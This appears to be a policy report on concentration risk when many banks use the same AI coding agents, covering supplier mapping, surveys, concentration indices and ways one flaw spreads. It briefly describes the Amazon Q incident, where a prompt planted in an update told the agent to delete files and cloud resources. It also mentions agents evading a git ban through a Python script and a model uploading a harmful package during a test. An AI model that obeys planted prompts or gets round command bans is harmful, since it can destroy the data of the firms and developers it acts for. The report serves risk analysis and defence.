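# Concentration risk when many financial firms use the same AI coding agent

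## What coding agents do in a financial firm and what concentration risk means

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, writes and changes code, runs commands and tests, and works through a task in many steps. Banks, insurers and market operators increasingly use these agents, which they buy from a few suppliers, to write and maintain the software behind payments, trading, lending and customer accounts. Concentration risk is the danger that comes from depending on one supplier or a few. A single firm can face this risk, as can a whole industry when many firms depend on the same supplier.

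Earlier coding assistants produced text, which a programmer then had to paste, compile and test. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. With these tools, the model can respond with an action, such as opening a file or running a command (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, 2026). The result goes back to the model, which continues working without waiting for a person.

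### One code change, from request to live system

Suppose a bank has to upgrade a software library, a package of ready-made code that its payments application uses. The new version works slightly differently, so dozens of files need edits. American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* describes this kind of upgrade as a typical early job for Devin, an agent from the startup Cognition.

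Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, builds a minimal agent called Ark to document what happens after a developer types the request. The client software (the program through which the model reads files and runs commands) combines the request with standing instructions, called the system prompt, and a record of the work so far. It sends this text to the underlying model, the large language model that does the reasoning. The model replies with one action, such as searching the repository (the store of the application's code) for every use of the old library. The client software runs the search, adds the result to the record and sends everything again, because the model retains nothing between requests.

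Working in rounds, the agent finds and reads the relevant files, chooses a plan, edits the code and runs the application's tests. If a test fails, the agent adds the error message to the record and the model tries again. In Ark, this loop is 18 lines of code. The loop ends when the model returns a patch, a line-by-line list of proposed changes.

David Griffiths, Citi's chief technology officer, told American Banker that the bank's agents could not deploy code. They handed a proposed change to a developer, who accepted it only after automated tests and human review. Deutsche Bank also never lets developers deploy AI-generated code without review, and it holds them accountable for every line, Reeves (2026) writes in *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking*. After approval, the bank releases the change, often to a small group of servers or customers first. The reviews, tests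 and staged rollout, together called the release checks, are the bank's main chance to catch an agent's mistake before customers run into it.

The chance of catching an error depends on who or what checks the code. Reeves says recent models also help considerably with code review, and Griffiths praised Devin for writing tests. This saves time, but if the same underlying model writes a change, tests it and reviews it, the checks may miss the errors that model tends to make. Banks also differ in how they adopt these tools. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026), Goldman Sachs limits AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while the Japanese bank MUFG has built its own alternative to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

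### The layers underneath

An agent looks like one product to the developer who uses it. It rests on several layers, and different companies may supply them.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Picks the next action and writes the code | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra |
| Client software | Assembles the text for the model, runs commands, applies permissions | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor |
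| Connected tools and packages | Let the agent reach other systems, or supply code that it installs | Test runners, software libraries, links to outside services |
| Hosting cloud | Supplies the computers on which the model runs, and often the bank's own systems too | Google Cloud |

A coding agent's product name is a poor guide to which model or cloud provider it depends on. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests agents on investigations of cloud systems, observes that Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot share the same basic loop. They differ in their interface, underlying model and handling of tools. Two banks that use competing products may therefore depend on the same model, or on the same cloud provider even if their models differ.

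Both the model and the client software affect the quality of the work. Valente first ran Ark on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found their performance generally unsatisfactory. With a commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini, Ark became more stable and solved 8 of 10 test tasks. The wording of the system prompt also mattered. The model sometimes proposed edits to files it had never read, so Valente added an instruction to read every file before changing it. In a commercial agent, the supplier normally writes such instructions and the client software sends them with each request, so one edit by the supplier can change how the agent works at every customer.

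### What the agent may do

An agent that can run commands does so with the developer's permissions by default. Anthropic's user guide, *How Claude Code works*, states that the agent can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that on a developer's own laptop, this gives the agent access to passwords and login credentials. If the developer can change a live database from that laptop, the agent can in principle change it too.

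Several settings in Claude Code limit what the agent can do on its own. In "plan" mode, it explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In "manual" mode, it asks before each file edit or command. In "auto" mode, a second automated system, called a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, and a firm can set policies for its whole organisation. Claude Code also keeps copies of files so that developers can reverse edits, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

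None of these controls is fully reliable. Step-by-step approval works as long as people pay attention, but Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything. Lists of forbidden commands can also fail. The same researchers cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the version-control program git by running it through a Python script. Written instructions to the model help only some of the time. A bank is better protected if it gives the agent no credentials for live systems and no way to release code.

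### Dependence while building and dependence while running

If a bank's coding agent stopped working, card payments would still go through and customers could still log in, but developers would have to write code by hand or wait. The bank depends on the agent at build time, when people are making or changing software. A cloud outage can take down the banking app within minutes because the bank depends on its cloud provider at run time, when the software is serving customers.

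Code that the agent has already written stays in use when the agent is down, and even after the bank cancels the contract. A flaw in that code may go unnoticed for months until a particular date, an unusual payment or a burst of traffic triggers it. Switching suppliers can replace an unavailable agent, but it does not fix flawed code that is already live. A supervisor who asks only how long a bank could manage without its agent will therefore tend to underestimate the bank's dependence on it.

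The boundary is not always clear. If a bank must close a security hole the same day and its developers have come to rely on the agent, an outage prolongs the emergency. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that programmers may lose skills through such reliance, but they think no technical measure can fix this. Claude Code can also run inside the automated pipelines that test and release software, where an outage could delay a release. A bank may also use the same underlying model in a customer-service chatbot, which creates ordinary run-time dependence on the same supplier.

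### One firm's reliance and the whole system's

The usual definitions come from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Third-party risks* (2026) describes bank-level concentration risk as the risk from depending on one supplier, or a limited number, where a failure could affect the bank's critical operations. A bank that buys from several suppliers still has a concentration if they all depend on the same company further down the supply chain, which the Committee calls an "nth party". A bank using three coding products built on the same underlying model would be an example. This report uses the term "firm-level concentration" for firms of every kind.

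System-level concentration occurs when many firms rely on the same supplier. The Basel Committee makes each bank responsible for managing its own exposure and gives supervisors a role in monitoring concentration across the system. It also wants banks to consider how important a supplier is to the system, using whatever reliable information they can get. But a bank can't see its competitors' contracts. Hundreds of firms could each rely modestly on the same supplier without any of them knowing the total.

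A high market share does not by itself mean that firms will fail together. Their failures must also be correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. In a hypothetical example, three banks each have a serious software fault on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, all three banks have one on the same day once in a billion days. If a shared defect causes every fault and hits all three banks at once, this happens once in 1,000 days, although each bank's own record looks the same in both cases.

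A "common cause" is a single event or defect that makes several firms fail at once, such as a supplier's outage or a faulty update to the client software. Flawed code fits this definition less neatly because many firms could have the same flaw but fail on different days, when different things trigger it.

### Why a sensible choice for each bank can be risky for all

Griffiths told American Banker that an agent would give "a consistent result every time", while 100 developers would not. This overstates the consistency, since a language model can answer the same request differently on different runs. Still, consistency is a good reason for a bank to want an agent, because it makes software easier and cheaper to manage. But if fifty banks use the same agent, they could all end up with the same mistake in their software.

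Cloud computing raised this problem earlier. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), written for the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, models 20 clearing members, the firms that deal directly with a clearing house, which either run their own systems or share a few cloud providers. In the model, a firm on its own systems has a 0.18% chance of a new outage in any hour. On the cloud the chance falls to 0.056%, which gives each firm a reason to move even though repairs take longer. But a provider's outage hits all its clients together, and the modeled risk of three firms being down at once for at least two hours is about a thousand times as high as when firms run their own systems.

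If every firm keeps a second provider as a backup, the risk returns to roughly its original level. Asensio and colleagues find that a firm may still decline to pay for a backup, even when the system would be better off if every firm paid for one, because much of the benefit goes to others. Economists call such a side effect an externality, and it is the standard argument for setting a rule instead of leaving the choice to each firm. This reasoning about incentives applies to coding agents too, but the thousandfold figure deserves little weight here. The model assumes that firms' own outages are independent, which Asensio and colleagues concede exaggerates the contrast, and a coding agent outage does not stop clearing.

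The same conflict arises in investment. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* studies banks that spread their money over many assets. This makes each bank safer, but if they all spread their money in the same way, they become more likely to fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that harm can arise even without a shock. In its model of firms that screen candidates, every firm can adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and society can still end up worse off than before the algorithm existed.

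Researchers disagree about how much worse a shared algorithm makes outcomes. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, generalise that model and prove that when firms choose separately, the result for society is within a factor of two of the best possible outcome. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that the common objections to a single shared algorithm either fail or are not decisive. Both papers are useful checks on a loose analogy, but they concern decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and several banks being unable to make payments on the same morning would be a different sort of loss.

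Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, reviewed reports by five financial authorities in *Good AI, bad for banks?* and found that supplier concentration was among the four AI risks they raised most often. Kerbl is not convinced that it threatens stability, because the number of AI developers is large and growing, and higher prices would hurt consumers without endangering the financial system. This argument addresses price and choice of supplier, but not what happens when many banks already have the same defect in live code.

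VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* argues that shared infrastructure brings stability in the short and medium term but makes a catastrophic event more likely. It reserves the term "systemic crisis" for a serious financial crisis that can end in a recession, so an IT failure can cost tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars without being one. By that standard, even a coding flaw that hit many banks at once might be costly but not systemic.

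To judge the risk, a supervisor has to find out which firms depend on which agent, trace how a flaw could reach their live systems, estimate whether the errors would occur at the same time, and work out the likely damage. The supervisor can then turn to the legal questions of what each firm must already do under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's rules, whether to supervise the supplier directly, and what to require.

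## Finding out which firms depend on which agent

Supervisors can add up dependence across the financial system only if each firm records its own dependence in a comparable form. Each firm needs to record which products its developers use, which model and hosting cloud each product relies on, which critical systems contain code that an agent changed, and what the agent has permission to do.

### Mapping one firm

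A firm can start with its technology contracts, but these may not cover every coding agent it uses. Developers can pay for a tool themselves, or download free client software and connect it to a model through the firm's cloud account. Expense claims, network logs and software inventories of developers' machines should reveal many of these cases. The firm also has to ask its vendors and contractors which agents they use, because a bank that bans coding agents may still run a payments package whose vendor used one.

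General statements about a bank's AI policy are a poor guide to its use of coding agents, because a bank can keep its staff off a public chatbot and still license a coding agent for its engineers. Blake (2026), in *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan*, lists Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that have limited employees' use of tools like ChatGPT. Yet Citi is giving Devin to its developers, and Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, reports that Bank of America has deepened its use of AI to help developers write code.

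The next job is to trace each product to its underlying model. Some products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, let the developer choose among models from different companies, and the supplier may change the default. The firm therefore has to ask which models the product can use, which is the default, and how much notice the supplier gives of a change. The answers may lack detail. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a February discussion of how little firms can see of their suppliers' model design, performance changes and update schedules. Members added that suppliers often make changes at short notice. A useful map therefore needs model versions and dates, because an entry that just reads "Claude" won't show whether two banks were using the same version on the day a fault appeared.

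The cloud needs two entries, one for the client software and one for the model, because they can run in different places. Blake reports that JPMorgan runs Claude agents in containers (sealed-off computing environments) on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agents therefore handle files and run commands on AWS, but the model may run elsewhere, since a bank can buy access to Anthropic's models from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider.

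To find the code that an agent changed, the firm can search its version history, the log that software teams keep of every change. Claude Code can add a line to each change naming itself as co-author, which makes the search easier. But a firm can switch that line off, and a developer can paste agent-written code into their own changes, so the search may not find all of the agent's code. Counting lines of code doesn't help much, because ten changed lines in the program that authorises card payments can matter more than ten thousand lines of tests. For each critical system, the firm should record which components the agent has changed and keep that record after the contract ends.

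The same product can run with different permissions. In JPMorgan's earlier pilots, developers ran Claude Code directly from their desktops, which gave it broader access. The bank's newer environment, Devspace, grants Claude Code access for one task at a time and logs that access throughout. A malfunctioning agent could therefore do far more damage in the pilots than in Devspace. The logs also give the bank a much more reliable record of what the agent accessed than developers' memories would.

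For a hypothetical bank with two coding products, the finished map might look like this:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 employees | 200 contractors |
| Contract with | The model's developer | A software startup |
| Underlying model | Model X | Model X by default, model Y on request |
| Cloud that hosts the model | Cloud 1 | Cloud 2 |
| Critical systems with changed code | Card payments, customer login | Card payments |
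| Permissions | Edits files and runs tests | Edits files, runs tests and reads a copy of the customer database |

Most of the bank's coding work goes to model X, which has changed the card payments system through both suppliers' products. The purchasing department would count two suppliers and might wrongly think the bank is well diversified.

### What DORA's registers capture and miss

EU supervisors already have some of this information. DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of information, which lists its contracts with outside suppliers of technology services, and to report it to the authorities. The firm uses standard templates to record the supplier, the type of service and the business function it supports. If that function is critical or important, the firm must also report how easily it could replace the supplier and which subcontractors the service depends on. Since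 all firms fill in the same templates, the authorities can combine the registers and count how many banks buy directly from Anthropic or Cognition.

The count becomes unreliable when a bank uses a model through another supplier. Suppose a bank licenses a coding product from a startup, which pays OpenAI for the model. The bank lists the startup in its register as the direct supplier. It has to list OpenAI only if the product supports a critical or important function and the model underpins the service. The bank can reasonably argue that its payment service doesn't depend on a coding tool, because payments continue when the tool is down. If it takes that view, it lists only the startup. Fifty banks could use the same model through ten startups, and their combined registers would show ten modest suppliers.

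The registers may also fail to identify a model bought through a cloud provider. The contract is with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often as part of a much larger agreement, and the entry may describe only a cloud service. The registers leave out free tools and personal subscriptions, for which the firm has no contract. They list vendors of banking software, but not necessarily the coding agents that those vendors' developers use.

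Even a complete register would list only contracts. It would not show which systems contain agent-written code, what an agent is allowed to do, or which model version was in use in a given month. The register is therefore useful for finding the firms and suppliers to question, but a supervisor who only counted Anthropic's entries would probably underestimate how many firms depend on it.

### What is known about individual banks

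Press reports show which agents some firms use. Barclays expects half of its developers to be using Claude Code by the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), published on 1 October. This is the clearest public figure for any large bank's reliance on a single coding agent, but it is a target, and it would count a developer who opens the tool once a week the same as one who leaves it running all day.

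In June 2026 a JPMorgan executive warned that some engineers were "spending more on tokens than their salary", tokens being the units of text that model suppliers charge for. In July the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called token costs "trivial" but expected them to accelerate in the second half of the year. Blake reports that by September the bank had capped Claude Code spending at $2,000 a month for certain engineers, who can ask for more. Blake's account is second-hand, since it draws on internal messages that had already come out, but it suggests that at least some of the bank's engineers use Claude Code heavily.

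Goldman Sachs encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then pulled back, citing productivity and risk management. PYMNTS reported in early November that the bank's limits leave Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools largely to engineers. This reduces the number of people who can produce faulty software, but does much less to reduce the bank's dependence on the two suppliers, since engineers write and maintain its critical systems.

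Other banks' figures reveal little about which models they depend on. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers. BNY, a large American custody bank, runs over 400 AI-enabled solutions through its own platform, Eliza. But an in-house platform can run on another company's model, and PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that BNY also uses Claude in its operations. MUFG's alternative to Claude Code may also run on another company's model. Writing its own client software would protect a bank from a faulty update to Claude Code, but not from a weakness in a model it rents from someone else.

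Anthropic, which supplies Claude, said in November 2026 that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, a ranking of American companies by revenue, were all its customers. That claim covers every kind of use, not only coding. Barclays, for example, processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude, and the investment firm Citadel uses it for financial modelling. A supervisor cannot tell from either use who writes the firm's code, although the email processing does make Barclays dependent on Anthropic at run time.

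A customer of one supplier may also use others. Kell reports that Morgan Stanley, which began a partnership with OpenAI in 2022, also works closely with Anthropic and xAI. Citi is a Devin customer but built its AI wealth adviser, Citi Sky, with technology from Google.

These reports show that several very large banks use the same product, Claude Code, in the same months, which is reason enough for a supervisor to collect proper data. The reports can't be combined to measure market share, because a share of developers, a spending cap, a headcount and a list of customers can't be added together. They also mostly cover large banks that attract press coverage, and contain almost nothing about insurers, market operators or small lenders.

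### What the surveys measure

The broadest official evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The survey, published on 26 October 2026, drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, including its detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Coding agents and general office agents were the most common types.

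Only 2% of firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy, while 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. At most 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments or executing trades, or planned to within the next year. These figures are reassuring about agents that act in live systems, but a coding agent that isn't allowed to make payments can still affect them by changing the payment software.

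The survey's best-known finding is that outside suppliers provided 53% of high-materiality AI systems, up from 35% in 2024. Materiality is the firm's own rating of how much a system matters to its business. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports other figures that make the rise harder to interpret. Firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% two years earlier, although the number of highly material systems rose. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of all the systems, so percentages of systems largely reflect what a few heavy users do.

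The 53% may barely cover coding agents, if at all. The survey counts AI systems, so an agent counts once however many applications it has changed. A bank might well rate it as unimportant because customers never use it. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), low and medium ratings were most common in operations and IT, where most firms would presumably list a coding tool. The 53% is good evidence that firms increasingly rely on outside suppliers for important AI, but it does not measure the share of critical software that an outside agent has written.

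The survey also found that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they used, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Many firms will therefore have to ask their suppliers which model a product uses. A supervisor who surveys 200 firms could get 200 answers that repeat what a few suppliers told the firms. It may be quicker to ask the suppliers directly and use the firms' answers as a check.

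UK data on supplier shares is better for clouds than for models. DIGIT reports that in 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. Wraight gives no equivalent breakdown for models, but the 2024 edition of the survey does. It asked each firm to name its top three model suppliers, and the three named most often received 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. The Bank of England did not identify them. The 44% figure is also dated, because foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind coding agents) made up only 17% of AI uses at the time. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems.

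The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April, found that 76% of the financial firms in its global survey used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These percentages add up to 183%, so many firms must use more than one supplier. They cover any use of a model, from customer service to fraud detection, and a bank with one small OpenAI experiment counts as much as a bank that runs everything on OpenAI's models. Neither these percentages nor the reports about named banks, which mostly concern Claude Code, show which supplier leads in coding.

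The Cambridge survey also found that 75% of firms had reached at least the pilot stage with AI in software engineering, with 42% having fully deployed it and 33% still developing it. This made software engineering the industry's most mature use of AI, but the category can include simple code completion as well as agents. For agentic AI of every kind, 52% had reached at least the pilot stage, with 29% still running pilots. Agent adoption was higher among the 203 fintechs in the sample (57%) than among the 149 traditional institutions (45%), so the overall rates are probably somewhat too high for large banks, at least as of the survey date.

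International work on monitoring is at an earlier stage. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed indicators in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The indicators cover dependence on third parties and concentration among suppliers, as well as risks such as cyberattacks and correlated trading. The FSB acknowledged that authorities lack common definitions and struggle to judge how critical an AI service is. Both problems are acute for coding agents. One authority could classify an agent as a software licence while another classifies it as an AI service, and a measure of criticality based on outages would miss the code the agent has already written.

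### Putting a number on concentration

Once a supervisor has the maps, the usual way to summarise them is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 if everyone uses the same supplier and approaches 0 if the market is split among a great many small ones. Take ten banks of equal size that use four coding products, with four banks on the first, three on the second, two on the third and one on the last:

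0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Now suppose the supervisor traces the products to their models and finds that the two most popular ones run on model X, while the other two run on model Y. Seven banks depend on X and three on Y:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

The banks haven't changed anything, but measured concentration has almost doubled. Ten banks make 45 possible pairs, of which 10 share a product and 24 share a model. If the same cloud provider hosts both models, all 45 pairs share a cloud and the index for that layer is 1. A supervisor should calculate the index separately for products, models and clouds, because it can be low for one layer and high for another.

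Published data are too coarse for this calculation. If three model suppliers together received 44% of mentions in the 2024 UK survey, the index could be anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.19. It would be near the low end if the three had equal shares and the rest of the market was widely scattered, and near the high end if one of them had nearly all of the 44%. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated, but that threshold concerns competition and prices, not shared failures. The Cambridge percentages can't be used in the formula because the same firm can be counted under OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Squaring and adding those three figures gives 1.025, which is above the index's maximum of 1.

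One fix is to divide each bank's use among its tools, so that the shares add up to 1 again. A bank that does half its agent work with model X and half with model Y then contributes half a bank to each. The arithmetic works, but the result can mislead, as two hypothetical arrangements of ten equal banks show:

| | Each bank uses one model | Each bank uses both models |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Five banks use X, five use Y | All ten split their work equally between X and Y |
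| Herfindahl index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Banks that may have a flaw from X in their code | 5 | 10 |
| Banks with no working agent if X goes down | 5 | 0 |

The index is the same, but using both models makes the banks safer against an outage and exposes more of them to flawed code. A bank that adds a second coding agent as a backup usually wants protection from an outage. If its developers use both agents every day, the bank is also exposed to the errors the second model tends to make. Testing the backup regularly but otherwise leaving it idle would give most of the protection without this added exposure, though developers may be slow with a tool they hardly use.

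For this reason, two counts are more informative than the index when banks use several tools. One is the number of banks with code from a given model in at least one critical system. The other is the number of banks that could continue urgent software work if that model became unavailable. Both counts require the system-by-system records from each firm's map, which the DORA registers and the surveys don't provide.

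Counting banks equally is a further simplification. Suppose one of the ten banks handles half of the country's payments and the other nine share the rest equally. If that bank and two others use model X, only three of the ten banks use the model, but they handle about 61% of payments. The weights should also depend on the service, since a bank that dominates payments may do little mortgage lending. An insurer or a clearing house may account for very little of the payment volume, so the supervisor would need a separate count for the services it provides.

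## How one flaw could reach many firms

A problem with a shared AI coding agent could reach many firms in five main ways. First, the service can stop, or a firm can lose the right to use it. Second, someone can tamper with an update to the client software. Third, the model can write the same weakness into many firms' code. Fourth, a new version of the model can behave differently from the previous one. Fifth, agents at several firms can take the same harmful action. A bank would notice an outage within minutes, but it might not notice a shared weakness for years.

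### The service stops or becomes unavailable

An agent sends a request to the supplier's computers at every step, so if those computers stop responding, every customer's agent stops within minutes. Developers notice immediately, but the banks' live services keep running. The banks mostly lose working time, unless they need an urgent repair that day.

A bank with a backup agent can keep working when its main one fails, provided the second supplier can handle the extra demand. In the earlier example, seven of the ten banks used model X and three used model Y. If X fails and all seven switch, banks' demand for Y rises to more than three times its usual level, and X's customers in other industries will be switching too. The UK's AI Consortium, a group from industry and academia that advises the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed this problem in February 2026. The Bank's minutes record members'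 concern that concentrated computing capacity and expertise could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used AI service is disrupted.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, reports that when the bank withdrew Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools from traders and bankers this autumn, they had no internal substitute and their work slowed down again. Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading, among other things. The bank restricted access by choice and its engineers kept theirs, so the case is little evidence of how it would maintain its critical systems without an agent.

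A price rise would affect firms more slowly than an outage. Vyskočil and colleagues note that suppliers have already raised prices several times for API access, the metered connection that agents need. JPMorgan reportedly caps some engineers' spending at $2,000 a month. If prices doubled, an engineer at that cap could buy only half as much agent work. All customers might face the rise on the same date, but each could decide which work to cut. Projects would slow down, but a price rise alone would be unlikely to cause failures. Vyskočil and colleagues suggest open models, which a firm can run on its own computers, as an alternative, though many leading models are not open.

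A supplier's terms can also exclude customers in one place without affecting those elsewhere. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs had barred its bankers in Hong Kong from using Anthropic's models, which they had been using through an internal AI platform. According to the news site Zawya, the bank consulted Anthropic, took a strict view of its contract and concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any Anthropic products, which would include Claude Code. Anthropic said that it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong, so the bank may have been relying on access that the terms never promised.

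JPMorgan followed in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, reports that the bank removed Claude from its list of approved models in Hong Kong because of the wording of Anthropic's usage terms. The two banks shared a supplier and had similar legal concerns, but each chose when to act, which gave it time to prepare. The two news reports were about seven weeks apart. If Anthropic blocked all users in Hong Kong, or the US government ordered it to, every bank in the city could lose access on the same day. Stanciuc links the banks' decisions to tightening US policy on AI and China, which makes such an order conceivable.

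A regional ban on Claude could matter even if it affected few of a bank's staff, because some global banks rely on developers in Asia to repair systems while their colleagues in London and New York are off duty. Those developers could still work on the code by hand or with another approved model, but they might be slow if they had come to depend on Claude.

### Someone tampers with an update

The agent's client software changes often, and many developers let it update automatically, so anyone who can insert malicious code into an official update can reach many firms. A bank's release checks offer little protection because they examine the bank's own code before it goes live, and by then the updated client is already running on developers' machines.

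In July 2025 an attacker used this route against Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers add to their code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

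The added material included a prompt instructing the agent to delete files and cloud resources. An agent that followed it would have acted with the developer's permissions. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the official release to 17 July. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that outside researchers raised the alarm on 23 July and that Amazon published a clean version the next day.

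AWS found that the attacker's code changed nothing in customers' systems because a syntax error stopped it from running. Neither Amazon's release process nor its customers' defences stopped the attack. Checking the update's source would not have alerted a bank, because the update really did come from Amazon.

SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but this is the total since it first became available, and probably far fewer people received version 1.84.0. The six days before researchers discovered the flaw are more useful to a supervisor than the installation count. Suppose fifty banks use a product, and thirty install updates on the day of release while the other twenty wait ten days. A harmful update that researchers discover after six days reaches only the first thirty banks.

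Delaying updates also delays repairs to security flaws. In June 2026 Amazon disclosed a flaw in a component that its coding assistant uses in four code editors. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) warns that if a developer opened a maliciously crafted project and agreed to trust it, the component might run commands hidden in the project's files. Banks that delayed the repair stayed exposed for longer. The case also shows that using different editors may not diversify risk much, since all four relied on the same component.

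Undoing a tampered update takes work at every firm that installed it. Amazon withdrew version 1.84.0 to prevent new installations, but it had to ask customers to delete the copies already on developers' machines, along with any adapted versions that other programmers had made from the same code. Uninstalling the software is quick, but it cannot restore deleted data or protect accounts whose passwords have been stolen.

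Flaws can spread through software packages in a similar way, and agents can speed this up because they can find and install packages without asking anyone. Vyskočil and colleagues consider an attack especially devious when a malicious minor upgrade follows trustworthy versions of a package. They list three compromises from the spring of 2026, which affected Axios (a package for making web requests), LiteLLM (which lets one program connect to models from many suppliers), and the client for models from the French developer Mistral. Banks that had spread their work across suppliers could therefore still share LiteLLM, and the attackers tried to use it to steal the keys that agents need to log in to those suppliers.

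Even a package nobody knows can spread quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, had uploaded a harmful package to Python's public package registry during a security test. Android Authority reports that the package was online for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials. A tampered version of a package that thousands of firms already used could reach far more systems in the same time.

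### The model writes the same weakness into many firms' code

A model can spread a weakness to many firms without an attacker tampering with an update. Suppose a bank asks its agent to make a payments program retry requests that time out. The safe way is to give both attempts the same reference number, so the receiving system can recognise the second as a duplicate. If the model leaves this out, the program may still pass the bank's tests, because few of them simulate a slow network. Other banks that ask for the same feature may get the same omission, in code that looks slightly different.

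Months later, a payment network that all these banks use slows down for an hour. Requests time out, and every bank with the omission sends some payments twice. The slowdown triggers the flaw at all of them at once, even though they released their code on different dates. A security weakness can have the same effect if someone finds it at one bank and then looks for it at others.

The number of banks that release the flaw depends on their release checks. As an invented example, suppose forty banks request this feature and the model omits the reference number a quarter of the time, so ten banks have flawed code awaiting release. If each bank's checks work independently and catch nine in ten such flaws, about one bank releases the flaw. If all ten banks use the same model to review the code, and it misses the omission every time, all ten release it. The choice of reviewer can therefore matter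 as much as the quality of the code.

Reviewers also have more to read. Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argues that companies can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability. This is an opinion piece, but some of the research reviewed by Vyskočil and colleagues is consistent with it. Siddiq and colleagues examined over 33,000 code changes proposed by agents and found that proper review, especially of security, took more human effort. Mukherjee and colleagues observed that security flaws accumulate when an AI system repeatedly revises the same code. A bank whose agent edits the payments program every week therefore can't assume that later edits will fix flaws introduced by earlier ones.

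Weaknesses of this kind are hard to find because the affected code has no common name. When researchers discover a flaw in a software library, they can publish the library's name and the affected versions, and every bank can search its systems for them. When a model writes code separately for 40 banks, the variable names and layout may differ in each copy. A bank that discovers the omission may treat it as an ordinary programming mistake, fix it and tell nobody, because it has little reason to suspect that the other 39 asked for the same thing.

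A bank that keeps the component and version records described earlier can use them to narrow its search once another firm reports a flaw. It could also ask an agent to look for the flaw, but the model that made the omission may miss it again.

The repair would be slow because no supplier could send one patch to everyone. Anthropic or OpenAI could improve a model to stop producing the error, but the code already in the banks' systems would stay the same. Each bank would have to write, test and release its own correction, and the duplicate payments would have to be reversed separately.

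### A model update changes behaviour everywhere

A model's supplier can change how an agent works without changing any of the bank's software. The client software sends each request to a named model, and the supplier decides which version that name refers to. If the supplier switches to a newer version, customers who have not requested a specific one may get it within hours or days. A new system prompt or default setting, such as Claude Code's switch to auto mode, can have a similar effect.

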